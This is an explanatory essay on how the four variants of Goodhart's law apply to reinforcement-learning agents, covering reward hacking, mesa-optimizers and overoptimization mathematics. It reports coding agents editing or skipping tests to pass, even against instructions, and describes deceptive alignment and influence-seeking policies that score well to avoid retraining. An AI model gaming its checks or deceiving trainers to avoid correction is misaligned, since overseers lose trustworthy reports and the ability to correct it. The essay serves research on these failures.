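# Applying the four variants of Goodhart's law to reinforcement-learning agents: where the categories blur

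## What are the four variants of Goodhart's law, and how is a reinforcement-learning agent trained?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measures once someone uses it as a target. For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until schools start teaching to the exam. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) split it into four variants (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) according to how the connection breaks, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) described them in more detail. AI researchers have since applied these categories to reinforcement learning, a training method in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system so that it earns a higher score. The 2018 paper is about a regulator who picks a metric,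 and the categories fit that case much better than they fit a trained system.

One example is a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. The designer (the person or laboratory that chooses the reward) gives it a real software project with a bug. When the agent has finished, a script runs the project's tests, and the agent receives a reward only if they pass. The designer wants a repaired program, but some agents edit the tests instead. They loosen a check, mark a failing test to be skipped, or replace the expected output with whatever the broken program prints.

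Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, reviewed one model's attempts at its training tasks. The agent had changed the tests in 3.69% of attempts, and in 8.25% it had changed the test setup, such as time limits, configuration files or the selection of tests to run. In these environments, which the team had already hardened against known shortcuts, 47% of the first group and 41% of the second passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. The lower rates may well be because agents tamper mainly on tasks they are already failing. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so agents could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, a leading model of that year, passed 76% of one such set. The Claude models in the study cheated mostly by editing the tests, although their instructions explicitly forbade it.

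Each of the four variants arguably describes this hack. It can be read as regressional because a test suite is a rough measure of working code, and an algorithm that rewards passing tests rewards anything that leads to a pass, including errors in the measure. It seems extremal because passing tests went together with working code in the attempts the designer had in mind, and a doctored test suite is well outside them. It resembles the causal variant because the agent raised its score without fixing the bug. It could also be called adversarial because the agent acts for itself, under pressure toward high reward, while the designer wants good software.

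### The law and its four variants

Goodhart stated his law in a paper on British monetary policy, written for a July 1975 conference on monetary economics in Sydney: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, dates the law's first appearance to Goodhart's paper. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real patterns that depend on the institutions of the time, not coincidences in the data. When a central bank starts to use such a pattern to guide policy, it changes the conditions that kept the pattern steady.

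Manheim and Garrabrant use a more abstract setup, in which a system can be in many possible states. Each state has a value for the goal, G, which is what the regulator wants, and a value for the proxy, M, which is what the regulator can measure. Since the regulator can't observe G, they act on M, in the simplest case by allowing only states where M is at least some threshold c. Raising c means optimizing harder. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship between the proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". That phrase causes no difficulty for a regulator, because the person who has the goal also does the optimizing.

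The regressional variant requires only an imperfect measure. Selecting for M selects for both G and the difference between M and G. In the model, M = G + noise, where the noise is a random error with a bell-shaped distribution. A very high M usually combines a high G with a large positive error, so G is predictably lower than M. If G and the noise are independent and both have bell-shaped distributions with an average of zero and the same spread, the best guess for G is half of M. Garrabrant illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but the best player at the time of writing was 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

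A team that drafts by height alone still does better than one that drafts at random. Garrabrant rates this variant as by far the most benign because the option with the highest M is still the best bet, and the error lies in expecting too much of it. An early reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objected that this is not Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because selection in the model doesn't change the expected G for any given M. M and G correlate more weakly within the selected group, but the underlying relation between them still holds.

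In the extremal variant, the relation between the metric M and the goal G breaks down outside the range where it was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant write one version as a rule with a threshold, where G = M + x when M is no greater than a, and G = M + y when M is greater than a. If y is far below x, pushing M past a lowers G sharply. For example, height predicts basketball skill among people of more ordinary height, but a scout could not have used that relation to judge Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11". His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

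The 2018 paper distinguishes two causes of extremal Goodhart failure. In the first, the designer has fitted too simple a formula, which looks right over the observed range much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. In the second, the world or the measuring instrument behaves differently beyond some limit, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart with the step from interpolation to extrapolation. They find the extremal kind harder to anticipate because a proxy can look sound under weak optimization and give little or no warning before it fails.

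Causal failures come from intervening on the proxy. If the goal G causes the proxy M, or a third factor causes both, the two will correlate, but someone who raises M without acting on G or the third factor will leave G unchanged. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and starts practicing basketball, treating skill as a proxy for height. One test for this variant is to pick a skilled player at random from the existing population. That player will tend to be tall, so the failure appears only when someone intervenes to raise skill.

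Manheim and Garrabrant call the bluntest form of the causal variant "metric manipulation". Their example is a teacher who changes the grades, which raises M without anyone having learned anything. A footnote adds that this assumes the teacher is the regulator. If someone else regulates the teacher, the same change can fall under a different variant. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal variant, because he thought most AI did not act in environments where the problem could arise. A coding agent with permission to edit its own tests does act in such an environment.

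The adversarial variant brings in somebody else. Another agent has a goal W, which competes with G for the same resources. That agent knows that the regulator is optimizing M, and so arranges for high values of M to coincide with high values of W, which stops them from coinciding with high values of G. Aspiring professional basketball players might simply lie about their height. (The 2018 paper divides this variant further, partly by whether the regulator's own incentive gave the agent its motive.)

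Adversarial failures depend on who is acting and what they want, whereas regressional and extremal failures are patterns in the relation between M and G, and causal failures depend on the route of an intervention. An adversary also needs some way to spoil the proxy, and Manheim and Garrabrant let it use any of the other three variants. The variants therefore overlap by definition, and the paper notes that they "often occur together". Demski and Garrabrant add that the variants appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial.

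The scheme is still in use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it for separating harmless drift from optimization that seeks out the gap between proxy and goal. The paper also concludes from the wider literature that the gap is a property of the proxy and has nothing to do with the optimizer's intent. These two readings conflict when the optimizer is a machine whose intent, if it has any, is hard to establish.

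### Training a policy on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy. A policy acting in its surroundings is usually called an agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far to probabilities for its next action. A chess program's actions are moves, while a coding agent's actions are pieces of text, some of which are commands that a computer runs.

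An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. Rewards are numbers that may arrive at every step or only at the end, as with the tests. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. Researchers often discount later rewards a little, so that the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm updates the policy's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actions that led to high returns more likely. The new policy then tries again. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe this as a search that produces one candidate policy after another and tends to move toward those with higher reward, but is not guaranteed to find the best.

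*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a small-scale run of this kind. The researchers trained four open language models on 1,461 hard programming problems for 500 steps. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several solutions to the same problem from the policy and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward depended on the format of the model's reasoning and on a deliberately leaky checker, which a program could pass without solving the problem. The researchers also ran a strict checker on the same solutions, but they used its results only for their audit and not for training, so no update could favor a solution for being correct rather than just passing the leaky checker.

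Outside the laboratory, designers rarely have a strict checker, so the reward has to come from something easier to obtain. For code, this is usually an automatic grader. The Qwen Team builds its graders from changes that programmers have already made to public software projects. A pipeline separates each change into the repair and its tests, returns the project to its broken state, and writes a script that must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. This guarantees that the script can distinguish those two versions, but not that it measures what anyone wanted. *The Verification Horizon* describes a task whose entire instruction is five words about deleting a dataset, and whose test requires an output message containing a spelling mistake.

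When no program can judge an agent's work, designers train a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgments and scores outputs in place of a person. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which the experimenters froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the actual game plummeted.

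### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Results like that one are called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that does not serve the designer's goal. A single instance is called a hack. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking in terms of training, as optimization that shifts probability toward outputs that maximize the proxy while the true objective gets worse.

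Skalse and colleagues offer a stricter definition, which applies to the pair of proxy and goal rewards before any training takes place. Let M(A) be the average return of policy A under the proxy, and G(A) its average return under the goal. The pair is hackable if there are two policies A and B such that M(A) < M(B) but G(A) > G(B). Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that the owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher on M than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but lower on G. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom equally and the kitchen not at all, no such reversal exists, even though M still leaves out a room. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose their actions at random, a pair can rule out every reversal only if one of its rewards is constant over all policies, which gives the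 agent nothing to learn from. For any other pair, the theorem guarantees that some change of policy would raise M and lower G, but it doesn't establish whether a given training run will make that change.

Reward tampering is a narrower notion, in which the agent raises its reward by changing the process that computes or reports it, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests that score it. Older texts often call this wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from "gaming", where the reward process works as built and the agent exploits what it rewards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In *SpecBench*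 (2026), a coding agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs. Both cases count as gaming because the agents left the scoring process alone.

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking and call the distinction "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the state it evaluates contains traces of the tampering. Tampering also has no settled place among the four variants. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent seizing the source of its own reward might be a case of extremal Goodhart, causal Goodhart, a fifth variant, or something else.

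The four variants are awkward to apply to a reinforcement-learning agent partly because its policy is both a product of optimization and an actor. A basketball player who lies to a scout had ambitions before the scout arrived, whereas a coding agent may have a habit of editing tests only because such edits once earned reward and an update made them more likely. Even so, the agent itself edits the tests.

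The policy can often also reach whatever scores it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every task specification has some physical form, whether a program on a computer or preferences in a person's head, and an agent that acts in the world may be able to get at it. Coding agents have easy access because the tests tend to be in the same project as the bug. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on honest versions of the tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored the honest performance and stopped the edits, but agents still wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer.

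## Who is the optimizer when a policy is trained on a reward?

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as requiring an optimizer that intends the goal. Two of their variants also depend on who that optimizer is. A failure is causal when the regulator's action causes it, and adversarial when an agent with different goals from the regulator causes it. In reinforcement learning, the designer, the training algorithm and the policy could each be considered the optimizer, so the same failure can get a different label depending on which of them is treated as the regulator.

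### The designer, the training algorithm and the policy

The designer fits the definition well. A laboratory that trains a coding agent wants working software, so it intends G in the ordinary sense. It optimizes by choosing the reward, the tasks and finally the model to release. The regulator in the 2018 paper sees only M, whereas a designer usually has some other evidence about G. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training tends to produce, notes that developers usually check a model against evidence they kept out of training before deciding whether to deploy it. Using that evidence to decide on deployment amounts to a second round of selection.

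The training algorithm does most of the optimizing, but its only information about the quality of an attempt is the reward, so a deleted test can count for as much as a real repair. The algorithm "intends" G only in the sense that a thermostat "intends" a comfortable room, because somebody installed it for that purpose. Since M went up, the algorithm has failed only when judged by what the designer wanted.

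During an episode the coding agent typically receives no reward, because the script that computes it runs after the agent's last action. But the agent receives the task description, the files and the output of its own commands, and these often contain better evidence about G than the reward does. For example, a written ban on editing the tests is evidence about G that a pass-or-fail reward does not reflect. A policy can have such evidence without aiming at G, and researchers disagree about whether a trained policy aims at G, at M, at something else or at nothing in particular.

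Authors sometimes move between these levels without saying so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when a learned reward model is optimized too far, gives an example of causal Goodhart in which informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favor length. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better. Here the optimizer is the selection process. The same paper defines adversarial Goodhart as what occurs when "the policy actively manipulates the proxy", which makes the policy the optimizer. This definition also drops the 2018 requirement that the adversary have a different goal. The paper says that adversarial Goodhart was not expected in its experiments because the models were thought to be too weak for it.

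### Selection and control

The question is difficult partly because "optimization" covers two different activities, which *Selection vs Control* calls selection and control. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, is an example of selection. It constructs and scores one candidate solution after another, then outputs a single choice. Any candidate is available at any time, trying one doesn't make the next any better or worse, and only the final output counts. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It flies a single path with partial feedback from its sensors, and every turn it makes changes which turns it can still make.

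Selection and control differ in how an observer can measure their success. A selection process has an explicit set of options and an explicit score, so an observer can compare its output with an option picked at random. With a controller, the observer has to imagine the paths it didn't take and may also have to guess its goal.

Reinforcement learning involves both selection and control. Training is selection over policies. The algorithm runs a policy, scores its attempts and adjusts it. The task resets after every attempt, nobody uses the code that the early versions wrote, and what matters is the final policy. Within an episode, the agent is a controller. If it overwrites a file, it has to work with the overwritten file for the rest of the episode. *Selection vs Control* observes that reinforcement learning grew out of the control problem, in which an agent learns as it goes and every outcome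 counts, but that people now often use it to produce an agent.

Training is not pure selection, because the algorithm learns only from attempts that the current policy makes, so early habits affect what it can select later. For example, a policy that never tries editing the tests is never rewarded for it. The policy can also do its own selection within an episode. A coding agent can write a patch, run the tests, undo the patch, write another and keep whichever one passes, using something very close to M as the score. Chess programs work in a similar way, since every move counts in the real game but the program chooses it by searching through moves it never plays. A coding agent that works like this optimizes test results in the ordinary sense, whatever its motives.

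The essay tries several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact and finds a problem with each. Perfect feedback doesn't define selection, because gradient descent (the usual method for adjusting a neural network's parameters) selects on noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. A process also isn't necessarily selection just because earlier choices leave later options unchanged. A gambler who plays slot machines with fixed odds has the same options every time but pays for every pull, which makes the problem one of control. The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, and that some systems need both. That seems the right way to treat a trained policy.

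Some alignment researchers think regressional and extremal failures matter more for selection, and causal failures matter more for control. For example, a search through simulated rocket designs and routes may settle on a route that saves fuel by swinging close around the Sun but would kill the crew, because the score left the crew out. The bad design does no harm as long as somebody notices. But a rocket in flight can't start again, so if steering it changes the conditions its model relied on, it must carry on with a model that no longer applies. This pattern is only a tendency, because causal failures can also happen during selection. If engineers launch enough test rockets, the debris may start to wreck later tests.

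A stronger proposal would apply the four variants only to selection, perhaps with an exception for the causal one. A selection process has an explicit score, which we can compare with what the designer wanted. A missile, by contrast, may contain no explicit score, and observers infer its goal from its behavior. If that goal differs from the builder's purpose, the missile is misaligned even though there is no proxy.

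Reinforcement learning is a hard case for this proposal because the agent does respond to a definite signal. Its characteristic failure as a controller is wireheading, which the researcher who made the proposal had never been comfortable placing among the four variants. The distinction between selection and control may explain why. In selection, candidates have no influence over how the judge scores them, whereas a wireheading agent changes the scoring. Wireheading also requires a connection to the true goal that the agent can cut, such as a sensor that really did track G, while in pure selection the true value is out of reach from the start. The researcher soon backed away from the proposal and settled for the view that the categories do apply to controllers, but less simply.

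### Does the policy pursue its reward?

The training algorithm pushes M up, but *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that the policies it produces generally do not pursue M themselves. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In one example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press makes the robot more likely to grab trash when it sees some. The update can achieve this through computations that recognize trash and move the arm, without making the robot pursue button presses.

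An obvious objection is that training selects for policies that earn high reward. The essay answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim for it. It adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a policy that heads for red objects will score as well as one that heads for reward. The essay mostly acknowledges the argument's limits. The argument addresses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in agents that do not plan with a learned model of the world. The essay also allows that capable agents may come to care about reward secondarily.

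Critics reply that a policy with a good understanding of its situation would do better by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should tend to favor the reward-seeking policy. They also doubt the comparison with evolution. Human brains don't appear to be pure reinforcement learners, so people rarely making reward their main goal is weak evidence about systems that are. People also have a fairly strong desire for children and grandchildren who do well, which is fairly close to a desire for fitness.

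If reward and task always favored the same behavior during training, a policy that follows the reward and one that follows the task earn the same, and the reward gives no grounds for expecting one over the other. If they sometimes favored different behavior, the policy that follows the reward has an advantage. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that aims only to pass the correct tests misses out on some reward, because it could also have passed the faulty tests and scored higher with the reward model.

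But a policy can earn the maximum without seeking reward. The same essay describes a "kludge" of narrower motives, such as passing faulty tests where they exist and otherwise writing what the reward model scores highly. With the right weights on these motives, the policy scores just as well. A policy with a long-term aim of its own might also earn the maximum, in order to keep its influence after training. The critics' argument is therefore strong against expecting a leaky reward to produce a policy that simply does the task, but weaker as a case that the policy will care about reward itself. That case is somewhat stronger for language models, which have usually been trained on text about rewards and reinforcement learning before this kind of training begins. The robot in the trash example had no such earlier training, and *Reward is not the optimization target* did not analyze the effect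 of such training.

If the essay is right, M explains how the policy came about but not what it is trying to do, and the training algorithm is usually the only optimizer of M. On that view, a coding agent skips failing tests out of something like habit, and it may not find a new way to cheat when the old one stops working. If the critics are right, a capable policy is a second optimizer of M and can look for gaps between M and G that never came up in training.

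Calling a policy an optimizer of M is also ambiguous, because M could refer to several quantities that an agent might seek. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes policies that seek reward on the current episode from policies that seek the return on a single action, which counts only the rewards from that step onward. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, and the two kinds of policy ordinarily behave alike. They can behave differently when the training setup credits different actions by different standards.

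Another type of policy in Redwood Research's account, the influence-seeker, seeks influence over how the deployed system behaves. If developers honestly offered a model control over its own reward in a sealed test, a reward-seeker that trusted them would accept. An influence-seeker would decline, because accepting might lead the developers to retrain it or decide not to deploy it. An influence-seeker can look like an optimizer of M throughout training while aiming at something else.

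### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter standard for what counts as an optimizer. The system must search internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search, so it is a product of optimization and not an optimizer. A training algorithm qualifies because it searches through parameters. If the policy it finds also qualifies, that policy is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the training algorithm is called the base optimizer.

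There are then two maximizations, one inside the other. Write θ for the parameters, π for a policy and O for the policy's own objective. If the mesa-optimizer plans perfectly, then

θ* = argmax over θ of E[M(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O(π | θ)].

The algorithm chooses parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on M, and the policy chooses its behavior by O. Because the algorithm doesn't evaluate O directly, training can produce a policy with any objective that leads to high-scoring behavior in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which objective it had learned.

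*Selection vs Control* objects that this standard recognizes only selection. It would exclude a guided missile that steers by formula and a plant, although both reach their ends effectively. Likewise, a policy could steer strongly toward high reward without any inner search, and by this standard it would not be an optimizer.

Where a policy does contain an optimizer, the four variants can apply again one level down. M takes the place of the goal, and the policy's own objective takes the place of the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues use the term pseudo-alignment for a policy that scores well in training while pursuing an objective that will part from M elsewhere. AI safety researchers have paired four kinds of pseudo-alignment with the four variants:

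- Approximate alignment corresponds to regressional Goodhart. The network can't represent M exactly, so its objective contains some error.
- Side-effect alignment corresponds to extremal Goodhart. A cleaning robot's objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This keeps floors clean in training, but when the robot gets the chance, it scatters the dust and sweeps again.
- Instrumental alignment corresponds to causal Goodhart. The robot's objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor is the easiest way to get dust until the robot comes across the soil in a potted plant.
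- Deceptive alignment corresponds to adversarial Goodhart. The policy scores well in training so that the algorithm will leave its objective alone.

The pairing doesn't hold up well in detail. Hubinger and colleagues separate side-effect from instrumental alignment by the direction of causation. In side-effect alignment, pursuing the policy's objective raises M, and in instrumental alignment, raising M serves the policy's objective. Both robots go wrong when they meet an option that training didn't offer, so the extremal label would suit either. In the same scheme, deceptive alignment is a form of instrumental alignment, so the pairing puts a type and its subtype under different variants. The pairing also leaves out suboptimality alignment, in which an agent behaves well because of a mistake. Their example is a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and cleans because it wrongly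 believes that vacuuming destroys dirt.

The potted plant example also shows that the Goodhart label can depend on whether we treat the training algorithm or the trained robot as the optimizer. Suppose the designer wants clean floors and rewards the robot for every gram of dust in its bag. A normal training room yields about 40 grams. Some rooms contain a plant, and in one of them the robot happens to vacuum up the soil and collects 900 grams. The training algorithm makes this behavior more likely, and the trained robot heads straight for the plants.

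If the training algorithm is the optimizer, the failure involves selection and is most naturally labeled extremal, because the algorithm selected a policy whose M lies far beyond the range in which a fuller bag meant a cleaner floor. If the robot is the regulator, the failure looks causal, because clean floors used to cause full bags and the robot filled its bag another way. If the designer is the regulator and the robot is a separate agent, the failure is adversarial, but only if the robot has a goal of its own that conflicts with the designer's. It has no such goal if the updates merely strengthened a habit of vacuuming soil.

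Now suppose that the designer rewards clean floors, as judged by a reliable inspector, and that the training rooms contain no plants. The robot still acquires dust in the bag as its own objective, because collecting dust and cleaning floors went together in every training room. In its first real home it vacuums up the soil, just as the other robot did, but here the soil would earn it no reward. M still tracks G, so this is not a reward hack. The Goodhart effect is between the robot's objective and M, and under the pairing it would count as causal.

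## Where does selecting for noise end and failure outside the familiar range begin?

If the training algorithm counts as the optimizer, it fails by selecting the wrong policies, and the obvious labels for this are regressional and extremal. In a regressional failure, selection picks up noise, and the goal G should keep rising with the proxy M, though by less than one would expect from M. In an extremal failure, selection leaves the range where M tracked G, and G may rise for a while and then fall. A rise followed by a fall doesn't prove that the failure is extremal, because noise alone can produce the same curve if large errors are common enough.

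### Two kinds of noise

In the regressional model, M = G + X, where X is noise. Suppose G and X are independent, and both have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If M equals m, a goal value of g requires an error of m − g, and the probability of that combination is proportional to

exp(−g²/2) × exp(−(m − g)²/2) = exp(−(g − m/2)²) × exp(−m²/4).

The last factor is the same for every g, so the rest gives a bell curve centered on m/2. The expected goal is 2 when M = 4, and 5 when M = 10. If the variances differ, the expected goal is m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)). High values of M overstate G, but a higher M always means a higher expected G.

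Now replace the noise with a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, whose density is 1/(π(1 + x²)). It also has a single hump around zero, but large errors are far more common. About 6% of Cauchy errors are larger than 10 in size, while a normal error of that size practically never happens. To find the expected goal at M = m, weight each possible g by its own probability and by the probability of an error of m − g. For large m, the second weight changes little over the values that G is likely to take:

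1/(1 + (m − g)²) ≈ [1/(1 + m²)] × [1 + 2mg/(1 + m²)].

Averaging over G, which has mean 0 and variance 1, gives an expected goal of about 2m/(1 + m²), or about 0.2 at m = 10. The approximation is poor for small m, where the expected goal has to be computed by numerical integration.

| M | Expected G, normal noise | Expected G, Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
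| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With Cauchy noise, expected G peaks when M is about 2.5, then falls back toward G's overall average. Beyond the peak, the option with the highest M is no longer the best choice. This happens because the two kinds of noise make different combinations of goal and error likely. With normal noise, a score of 10 is much more likely to come from a goal of 5 and an error of 5 than from a goal of 0 and an error of 10, because one very large deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones. With Cauchy noise, the goal of 0 and error of 10 is about 70,000 times as likely as the even split.

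The Cauchy case still fits the regressional label, because selection picks up error along with the goal. The error follows the same distribution everywhere, so there is no boundary where the relation changes. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model specifies normal noise, but other authors apply the label more widely. A technical appendix on this kind of failure is titled *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

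The extremal label fits too. Someone who had seen only values of M between −1 and 1 would find that G rises by about 0.45 for each point of M. Extending that line to M = 10 gives an expected G of 4.5, more than twenty times the correct value. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's case of a formula too simple to hold beyond the observed range. The label therefore depends on whether we classify the failure by the error, which makes it regressional, or by the observer's inference, which makes it extremal.

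### The overoptimization curves

The best-known curves of this shape in language-model training come from the OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the paper used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The score from this "gold" model served as G. The paper then used the gold model's labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, whose scores served as M.

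The researchers then optimized a language model against M in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest M. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. With G set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

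best-of-n: G(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. For best-of-n, G peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, G peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

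The paper attributes the gap between the slope of M and α to regressional effects, and most of the β term to extremal ones. In the normal model, G always rises with M. Since the gold score fell, either the noise did not meet the model's assumptions or another variant was involved. The researchers expected the cause to be mainly extremal, with the reward model failing on answers unlike those it was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which the paper interprets as greater robustness.

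That interpretation is plausible, but both numbers come from fitting a curve to average scores, and the experiment did not measure random error separately from failures on unfamiliar answers. The Cauchy example shows that we cannot tell from a fall in G which of them caused it. The interpretation of α also assumes that M grows roughly linearly with d, although the researchers reported that a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores poorly.

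### Heavy tails

Whether noise alone can make G fall depends on the tail of the noise distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as errors get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The Cauchy distribution is heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how M and G correlate among the options with the highest M. They call the effect weak if the correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that further selection does harm. With normal noise the effect is very weak, because the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, G rises to a plateau. If the noise follows a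 heavy-tailed power law, where the probability of an error of size x shrinks like a fixed power of x, G rises and then drops sharply.

The negative correlation arises because a power-law error that exceeds a high bar usually exceeds it by a lot. Suppose the bar is M = 10 and the density of the error shrinks like x to the power −3.5. An option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and an option with G = 0 needs at least 10. Among the options that pass, those with G = 1 have an average M of 16 and those with G = 0 average 16.7, so the worse options score higher on average.

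A strong correlation between M and G in the full population offers limited protection. As a rough guide for this kind of noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a correlation of 0.99 justifies keeping the top 14% of options but not a smaller share. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if G has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the highest scores mostly reflect very good options, and M becomes an excellent guide to G.

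These results concern choosing from a fixed set of options. Designers who train language models usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training maximizes the average of M minus λ times the KL divergence from that policy. They hope that a policy close to the starting one will stay where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this works if the error is light-tailed and independent of G, and G has a light tail but no upper limit. The expected value of G then grows without bound as the penalty weakens. The penalty can fail if M is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, because there are then policies with an arbitrarily high average M and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If G is light-tailed, such policies achieve no more of it than the starting policy did.

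The proof slightly raises the probability of rare outputs with very high scores. Suppose the starting policy produces an output with a score above one million once in a trillion attempts, and a new policy does so once in 100,000 attempts but otherwise behaves the same. The average score rises by at least about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If scores were normally distributed with variance 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

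It is hard to say whether this policy has left the familiar range. A score of one million is extreme, but the policy behaves almost exactly as it did before. The change is large, however, when measured by the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability, and comes to about 100 in this example. According to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, Cassidy Laidlaw and coauthors proved in 2025 that limiting this divergence also limits the gap between proxy and goal, if the two correlate well enough under the starting policy.

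The theorems show that harmful policies exist but don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies. The theorems about the KL penalty also require a finite mean, so they don't cover Cauchy noise. A separate theorem does cover it, and shows that if we keep only outputs with M above a threshold, the expected value of the goal returns to its original average as the threshold rises.

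Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The larger, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether they were truly heavy-tailed. The shape of the tail therefore depends partly on the policy that writes the outputs. A search for high-scoring sequences found none that would help a policy much. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

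### Independent and dependent error

If reward models have light-tailed errors, independent noise cannot explain why the gold score fell in the OpenAI experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and goal depend on each other. Optimizing toward large errors may lead a policy to produce features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Kwa and colleagues allow for other explanations, including heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models than in the open ones.

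This suggests a clearer distinction, in which a failure is regressional if the error is independent of the goal and extremal if it is not. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one of its authors explains that they assumed independence to study the regressional variant. The author considers the extremal variant more important overall, but adds that earlier work had already formalized it.

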